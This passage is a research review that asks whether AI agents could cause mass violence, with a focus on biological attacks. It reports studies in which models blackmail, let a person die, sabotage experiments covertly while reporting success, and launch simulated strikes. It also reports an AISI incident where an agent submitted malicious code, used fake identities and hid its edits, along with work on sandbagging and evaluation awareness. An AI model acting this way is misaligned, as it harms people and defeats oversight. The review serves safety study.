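A system as far beyond people as the one Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would be nearly certain to win, so it would gain from attacking even if cooperation was going well. This reasoning applies only to a system that is so likely to win, and it assumes that the system gives little or no weight to the lives of the people it would kill. The argument from sub-goals therefore gives some reason to expect that agents will resist shutdown, but a much weaker reason to expect mass killing, especially by agents that run in data centres that people maintain.

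### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated jobs

Anthropic tested models' reactions to shutdown in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study from June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the firm's plans, the blackmail stopped.

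In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring rescuers. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, leaving him to die in the story. The researchers acknowledged that this set-up was very contrived. They had deliberately left the models few options other than failing or doing harm, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often models would do harm in ordinary work.

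Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues tested newer models for other failures. In one scenario, an agent works on a fictional AI research project and has already objected, unsuccessfully, to an experiment that would stop a model from reporting on its own internal states. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those it did so secretly, for example by making the experiment ineffective and then reporting success. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, although all of them sometimes intervened openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of its 20 runs.

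A second experiment, by Lynch and colleagues, isolated the motive better. They asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction, such as helping with mass surveillance. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models out of refusing, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time. When told instead that the wrong label would discourage refusals, it gave that label 16.7 percent of the time. With no stated consequence, it did so 27.8 percent of the time. Each figure comes from 90 attempts on the same transcripts, so the stated consequence clearly affected the answers.

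This comes closer than the blackmail to showing an AI system with an aim of its own. Nobody had assigned Mythos Preview the goal of protecting other models' refusals. It presumably acquired that preference in training and then acted on it against its instructions. However, the preference was against helping to oppress people, which is unlikely to lead to mass murder. Clarifying the instructions with a stricter definition of "non-compliant" also sharply cut the wrong labels, to 6.7 percent. In most of the remaining cases, the model gave no usable label, usually because it declined to choose one.

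Lynch and colleagues warn against using their results to rank models, because they refined each scenario against particular models until those models misbehaved. Small samples also limit the results. If a model misbehaved in 14 percent of runs, about one in twenty tests of 20 runs each would show no misbehavior.

### Catastrophic actions against orders

Xu and colleagues tested much more destructive choices in *Nuclear Deployed*, a 2025 paper. They ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 models acted as autonomous agents in high-stakes situations where being helpful conflicted with avoiding harm. Some agents took catastrophic actions without being told to, then deceived people about it. Stronger reasoning often made this more common. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that some agents disobeyed a supervisor's commands and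 launched simulated nuclear strikes.

This is the most direct evidence that a language model can select mass violence without authorisation. But the simulations gave the agent the catastrophic action as an option, so it did not need to acquire a weapon and had much less need to think of using one. An agent that picks a strike from the available actions has not formed a lasting aim to kill people. The models were also from the generation of GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, which developers have since replaced several times. The experiment is better evidence of how a model would act if put in charge of a weapon than of whether it would seek one.

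### Reward-seeking

If training can make high scores a goal in themselves, a model might behave well only when that earns a high score. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. They then checked which side each version took. Later versions sided more with the grader.

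The result supports the idea that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue reward, which Turner's argument had left open. It doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released models, which do get safety training. Wanting to please the grader is also very different from wanting to hurt anyone. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced reward-seeker would try to take control of whatever produces its reward and then stop people from interfering. That would connect reward-seeking to violence, but only through the sub-goal argument, which assumes a system that can expect to beat humanity.

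### The British test of July 2026

Some of the best-documented unauthorised actions by AI agents took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

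In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

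The conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge look impossible by permitted means. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because the agent sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

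Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of its 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

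During the incident, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether this was an honest mistake. They replayed the incident for AISI with simulated tools and no internet connection, starting from a summary of the agent's work so far. They then added to the summary as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

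With about four added facts about the victim, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 facts added. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and all the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported that conclusion. In many other attacks, it didn't consider the possibility of harm. The researchers think the underlying motive was probably to complete the task, though they say this is hard to establish.

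They also built 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
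| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into difficulties or expected to. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. The later Claude models look much better in both their rates and their reasons, but it is unclear how much of the improvement is real, because they were also much more likely to suspect that they were taking an alignment test.

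### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a serious problem for research on aims, because a test of what a model *will* do is informative only if the model would do the same outside the test. It affects capability tests less, because a model that solves a problem during a test has shown that it can solve it.

Reassuring test results are weaker evidence because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. In the 2025 blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test.

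Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looks for signs of recognition in their internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked such signs to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this recognition changes behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such estimates, it's hard to say how much to discount a good test result.

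Alarming results can also be unreliable, because a model that treats a scenario as a puzzle or fiction may do things it wouldn't do to real people. In AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in a real network. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model most likely to suspect a test. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced that suspicion and 4 of the 8 where it didn't, but there were too few runs to show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely.

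However, a model's claim that its victims are simulated is a poor excuse, since Mythos 5 said this about a real person. The systems in Anthropic's four incidents were also real, although the instructions described a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says that nothing is real. That seems right for anything involving weapons, where a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation could kill people.

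Evaluation awareness probably undermines tests most when the aim being tested is starting a war or releasing a pathogen. Researchers can build a fairly convincing imitation of an office or a software project, because companies give agents that kind of work. It is much harder to build a convincing opportunity for an attack. A capable model would have good reason to suspect a test, so neither a refusal nor an attack would reveal much about what it would do with a real opportunity.

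### From cheating to mass violence

The tests show that some agents will deceive and harm people to finish a task. Mass violence differs from cheating in what it achieves for the agent, as well as in the number of victims, so it is not simply a further step on the same scale. Malicious code might have helped Mythos 5 get the data it was looking for, but killing thousands of people would not help with any task that a company normally gives an agent.

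The fictional executive's death in the server room is closer to murder, but the model only had to cancel one alert. A biological attack would require an agent to keep pursuing a lethal aim through a long project, with many chances to stop or ask for instructions. Mythos 5's unauthorised activity took place over about four days. No published experiment shows a model spending weeks or months on a plan to kill people.

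Developers also prohibit help with mass killing much more explicitly than AISI prohibited social engineering. The replays suggest that explicitness matters, because a direct prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in 22 of 25 samples. The three failures are a reason not to rely on prohibitions alone, since a 12 percent failure rate would be intolerable in a system with access to weapons. Nobody knows, however, whether a rule against mass killing would fail as often as a line in a summary of a hacking task.

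Serious incidents appear to be rare outside AISI's conditions. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet during a hacking test, and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts the first search had missed. A broader automated search of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and other tests, found the same four and nothing of similar or greater severity. Such searches can miss incidents, though. Järviniemi and colleagues note that motivated reasoning makes misbehaviour harder for monitors to catch, because the model's written reasoning gives an innocent explanation.

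Anthropic's estimate of the danger has risen slightly. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across most situations. The report lists as a limitation of this argument that models might recognise when they are being evaluated without anyone detecting it. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the hacking incidents. Anthropic was judging its own products, but raising the rating went against its commercial interest.

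Mass violence is a smaller departure from an agent's task when the task already involves force. An agent on a drug-research project would have to abandon its task to plan an epidemic, but one helping to run an air-defence network would only have to treat an unauthorised strike as the best way to protect the network, or mistake a real alert for a drill. The known failures (persistence, poor reasoning about which people are real, and disregard for unstated limits) would be enough to cause either error.

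## What AI systems know and can plan in biology

An AI system that aimed to release a pathogen would also have to know how. Today's models come closer to meeting this requirement than any other requirement for a biological attack. The best models outscore most virologists on written tests of practical virology. They also help beginners and experts write better plans, although expert graders haven't yet judged any plan fully workable. Nearly all of this evidence concerns people using AI, so it gives only a rough idea of what an AI agent could plan by itself.

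### What the tests can show

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers. Researchers compare a model's score with that of human experts, and they can reuse the questions to track progress from one model to the next. But because each question already points to what matters, these tests don't measure whether a model can work out what to ask, as someone planning a project from scratch must.

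Troubleshooting tests get closer to laboratory work. The model reads about a failed experiment and has to suggest what went wrong. Published papers rarely describe failed experiments, so a good score suggests that the model has some practical knowledge as well as textbook facts. The test is still easier than troubleshooting at the bench, because it gives the model details that a person there would first have to notice.

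In a planning exercise, people spend hours or days writing a plan for a whole project, and experts grade it. This tests whether someone can put the steps together, which separate questions can't do. But the graders can't try out a plan for a biological attack, so a grade is only their opinion of whether it would work.

A high grade can also be misleading if graders give partial credit. Suppose a plan has ten essential steps and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being right. The average score would be 90 percent, but only about 35 percent of plans would have all ten steps right, and the rest would fail as written. But people can correct mistakes as they carry out a plan, and a grade for the written plan doesn't measure that ability.

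Researchers can use any of these tests to measure *uplift*, or how much better people do with AI than with other resources such as the internet. They usually give some participants a model and let the others use only a search engine. The result depends on the comparison as well as the model, so if the participants without AI can find everything they need online, the uplift is zero even if the model can answer every question correctly.

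### Results since 2024

The early studies found little or no measurable uplift. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) studied 36 experts, students and novices who planned simulated attacks. Plans made with one language model scored slightly lower than plans made without one, and plans made with another scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The novices' plans had major flaws that made them extremely unlikely to succeed. But the participants used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

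OpenAI ran a similar study in 2024 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. These differences weren't statistically significant either.

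Neither study is good evidence about the systems of 2026, because both used far weaker models. The studies were also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

By 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, by Götting and colleagues, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with internet access, answering questions in their own specialities, averaged 22.1 percent correct. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and did better than 94 percent of the virologists. OpenAI and Google have since reported that later models also score far above the virologists.

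Other results are more mixed. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex scored about 44 percent on ProtocolQA, another troubleshooting test, compared with 54 percent for experts. AISI reported in December 2025 that leading models exceeded its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the models still struggled to design plasmids (small rings of DNA that biologists use routinely) from start to finish. AISI also cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work. The models it tested are now at least a year old, so the finding about plasmids may no longer hold.

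Models that can answer correctly don't necessarily help their users. In a 2025 paper by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, trained biologists had to predict the consequences of a biological risk that was new to them. Those with a language model did slightly worse than those without, though not significantly. In many cases, false information from the model had misled them.

The clearest evidence that AI now helps beginners comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), which compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only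 the internet on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

A ratio like this is a poor measure of how good the answers were, because improvements from 5 percent to 21 percent and from 20 percent to 83 percent are both about fourfold. The comparison with experts is more informative, because it shows that the assisted novices reached a level that normally takes years of training, though only in answering questions and not in laboratory work.

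Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better on these tasks than novices using the models, apparently because the novices asked the wrong things or failed to recognise a good answer. This is some of the best available evidence about what an agent could do without people.

Experts benefit from AI too. In 2025 Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on a virology planning task, and those with access to Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a 2026 planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview, experts scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it. The difference was statistically significant, unlike those in the 2024 studies, but Anthropic's graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

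Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, to work on two scenarios. One involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and the other involved rare-earth elements. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

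If a working day is eight hours and the teams used all 16 hours, Mythos 5.2 made the work seven or eight times faster. But this estimate relies on the graders' opinions, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken another way. Feasibility improved much less than speed, and no report in the series has scored more than 3 out of 10 for it.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, it cited studies that were only superficially relevant, and treated minor variations on existing work as new. An agent working alone would have to catch such mistakes itself, without a team of specialists who might notice them.

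### Company thresholds

AI companies use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic and OpenAI each define two main levels of biological and chemical capability. OpenAI's definitions here come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for classifying dangerous capabilities.

| Level | What a model at this level could do | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
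| Anthropic's CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Mythos 5 and 5.1 have reached it |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Do the work of the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 have not reached it |
| OpenAI's High | Give someone with basic training significant help in creating a known threat | OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as having reached it |
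| OpenAI's Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment | OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 at the level below |

The second half of OpenAI's Critical definition describes almost exactly the physical part of an AI-initiated attack. It doesn't require the aim to be the AI's own, since a person could have given the order. The other levels concern how much a model helps people. The classification of GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026).

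Anthropic has become less certain that its models fall short of CB-2. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed its mind. He also doubts that this method of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before someone used it. The first complaint seems hard to answer, because a company that sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and doesn't say in advance what result would count as reaching it has a lot of room to decide that its newest model falls just short. It's also reasonable to give little weight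 to exactly where the threshold is, since Anthropic already accepts that its models can help people make known weapons.

### Refusals, filters and access controls

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, and they restrict who can use the most capable versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

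These safeguards also hinder legitimate work, because the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines and drugs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5 so that it blocked about 85 percent fewer biology requests. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, but it still barred work with both beneficial and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology.

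SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests safeguards with sets of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk prompts. A good system answers the harmless ones and refuses the high-risk ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best-performing models refuse more than 90 percent of high-risk prompts, using both training and outside filters. Without the outside filters, GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers.

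Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants in the novice study had little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work, meaning work that could help or harm, despite the models' safeguards. This doesn't contradict SecureBio's result, because much dual-use information is also useful for ordinary research, and a developer may deliberately allow it while blocking the most dangerous requests. The two groups also tested different models.

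### Warnings from outside the tests

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases, discovered between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people had used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Two of the cases involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Such research enhances a pathogen to understand it better, and can help prevent pandemics. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern conduct significant dual-use research and routinely get around its access controls. It didn't claim that the users intended harm or that Claude had brought a biological attack closer.

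Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, gave a similar warning in his annual speech on 13 October, saying that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that his greatest concern about the misuse of AI is that terrorists could develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens. He also described AI itself as a risk, apart from its misuse.

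McCallum added that this potential had not yet been realised. He worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors" might gain new abilities if governments failed to limit the technology effectively, according to CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). MI5 has set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on AISI's expertise. As head of MI5, McCallum may know of cases he can't discuss, but his public remarks contain no evidence that outsiders can check, so they mainly show that the British government takes the danger seriously.

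Many specialists share his view. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over 100 national security experts. Bettelheim and Owens report that 70 percent thought AI had already meaningfully raised the chance that someone will develop a biological weapon, or would raise it within two to three years. They worried mainly about AI making such work easier for less skilled people and states. An AI system acting by itself is a different danger, so the survey and the five cases provide little evidence about how likely it is.

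Biologists also use AI systems other than language models. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used another kind of generative AI to design a virus that infects bacteria and is not found in nature. Earlier that year, researchers from six universities warned that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments. These tools produce designs on request and don't choose goals or manage projects themselves, but an AI agent could use them to do more than it could alone.

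### Whether knowledge was ever the main obstacle

Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. They think safety assessments have put too much weight on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. If such skill is essential, a chatbot's written advice can't replace it.

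Their argument starts with a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also consider past efforts to write down how to do difficult virological work. From these examples they identify what makes a technical project succeed, and argue that a language model can put it into words. They then talked with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on a test case. They conclude that existing benchmarks miss much of what matters and give false reassurance.

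The opposing view is that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even state programmes with money and trained scientists struggled to develop bioweapons, because much of their know-how belonged to particular teams, and secrecy and poor management made it hard to share. If she is right, a perfect written plan would remove only a small part of the difficulty.

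The bomb-maker's case is weaker evidence than it seems, because chemistry differs from working with living things, and one success shows that something is possible without showing how often people fail. The conversations with the models show what advice a user could get, but they don't test whether anyone could follow it. The historical failures don't settle the matter either, because the scientists in those programmes had no adviser who had read almost everything published in the field and could answer questions at any hour.

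Brent and McKelvey tested models of roughly the same generation as those in the RAND and OpenAI studies, which found little uplift. The findings are compatible because a model can give accurate instructions and still offer little advantage over the internet if a determined person could find similar instructions there. For an attack by an AI system, the accuracy of the instructions matters more than whether they improve on what a person could find online.

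The answer to this dispute also affects what help an agent would need. If written guidance is enough, an agent could direct a person with little training. If it isn't, the agent would need skilled people or machines that can do the work, however well it answers biology questions. Randomised trials in real laboratories test whether written guidance is enough more directly than any written exercise.

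### What changes when no user is asking

Uplift is the difference in scores between people who use a model and people who don't. In the Mythos Preview trial, experts scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, and neither figure is the model's own score. Uplift is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a model can plan alone. An agent might do worse than the experts it helps, because nobody would correct its mistakes, or better than a novice it helps, as the models in Zhang and colleagues' study often did.

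The biology tests also leave out some of the work an agent would have to do. Researchers tell participants what to plan, what to hand in and how long they have. An agent acting on its own would need to set its own objective and keep working towards it after setbacks. Experiments on whether agents can finish long software projects are only indirect evidence of whether they could do this.

Low scores are also less reassuring if the concern is that a model has aims of its own. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally elsewhere. They had instructed or trained the models to do this, so the result doesn't show that models do it spontaneously. But a model with a harmful aim would have a reason to sandbag, which could make low scores misleading but not high ones. Its developers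 might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

Developers designed most safeguards to deal with users. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic concluded from the five cases that it needs more information about accounts and institutions to tell whether a user is legitimate. Collecting that information is a sensible response to misuse, but Anthropic wouldn't learn much from it about actions an AI system took without authorisation.

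Refusal training might still help, because a model trained to turn down requests for a weapon could also become less inclined to pursue one unprompted, just as a person who refuses to help with a murder is usually unlikely to commit one. But the training might teach the model little more than which requests to decline. In replays of AISI's hacking incident, a direct instruction not to attack usually stopped Mythos 5. That is mildly encouraging, though the result may not apply to biology.

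Filters that scan a model's output depend less on who started the work. In principle, a filter could flag dangerous material in an agent's notes or messages just as it does in an answer to a user, though its effectiveness would depend on how much of the agent's activity it covers. Filters would also have more difficulty detecting an unauthorised project at an organisation that does legitimate work on pathogens, where dangerous-looking material is normal. A monitor there would have to assess the purpose of the work as well as its subject.

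No developer appears to have published a test of how well its biology safeguards work when nobody has made a harmful request. SecureBio's tests consist of prompts, and Anthropic's planning trials measure what people achieve with the model's help. A test could give an agent a long, legitimate biology task with an opportunity to depart from it, and record whether the safeguards detected any departure. Because the model might recognize that it was being tested, the result would be better evidence about the filters than about the model's inclinations.

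## Laboratories, materials and the physical side of a biological attack

An AI agent can write a plan for a biological attack, but carrying it out takes physical work, materials and a suitable place, so the agent would need people, or machines that people have set up. In a large laboratory trial in 2025, AI models helped beginners slightly at best. Robots can now do parts of routine laboratory work on an AI model's instructions, but in the best-documented demonstrations people still supplied the materials and prepared the machines.

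A Stanford team used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, but elite scientists in well-equipped laboratories still had to test hundreds of designs to find the right ones, according to *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026). Guerra, a biosecurity researcher at RAND, judged in September that AI models couldn't yet design viruses that infect humans.

### The Active Site trial

A written test can't establish whether people can carry out an AI model's advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real one. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet.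 The other 77 could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, without the companies' separate safety filters.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instruction in methods, and each had to work out alone how to do five tasks. Hong and colleagues treated three of these as the core: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. Assessors judged whether each sample was good enough without knowing which group it came from.

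Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. Active Site also published the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
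| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which people with AI finished about six days sooner. They also succeeded more often, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance in the full sample. It was significant among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, and in 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

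Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely, but it almost certainly didn't make it five times as likely. They chose this analysis after seeing the completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

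Multiplying the success rates for separate tasks can give a misleading estimate of how many people would complete them all. If success at each core task were independent, about 2 percent of the AI group and 1 percent of the internet group would have completed all three. The real figures were two to six times higher. One reason is that participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus task. Another is probably that the same few able or persistent people did well at several tasks, though nine finishers are too few to be sure.

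In a survey, specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. Both groups did worse, and the expected advantage for AI didn't appear. But the low success rates also made any effect of AI harder to detect. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73 percent chance of detecting one that tripled them. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large benefit from AI, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

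Part of the problem was that people struggled to get useful answers from the models. For the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have commented on one. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

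The trial could understate or overstate present-day risks. Its models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably give fewer wrong answers. People have also had more practice with AI since then. But someone starting from nothing would have had a much harder time than the participants, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project.

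In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who also built the risk model for lone attackers, says he thinks the results suggest that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. He reports that several people lowered their estimates somewhat. But he warns that trials like this may understate what people can do in the real world, where they have longer to learn and can use tools that others have built around the models. Four new frontier models also came out while the trial was running, so he proposes repeating such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, so that seems affordable.

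### The Los Alamos trial and the case for testing experts

A much smaller trial took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a research centre run for the American government. Romero-Severson and colleagues published it in December 2025, and *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) summarises the results. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried a harmless three-day exercise with bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it.

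With only ten people in the trial, this apparently large benefit is very weak evidence that AI helped. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without AI, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. The Los Alamos team said the trial was too small for firm statistical conclusions.

Its observations of what went wrong are more useful. In early trials of the set-up, the team used a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear, and it kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. An experienced technician would have ignored the advice, but the beginners lost time looking for the button. The problem became less common when the team switched to o1.

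Some critics think both trials tested the wrong people. Someone who has most of the skills but lacks one piece of knowledge can benefit from a model much sooner than a beginner. Past attackers have often been trained. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The critics argue that if regulators wait until beginners succeed, they will act years after AI has started to help experts.

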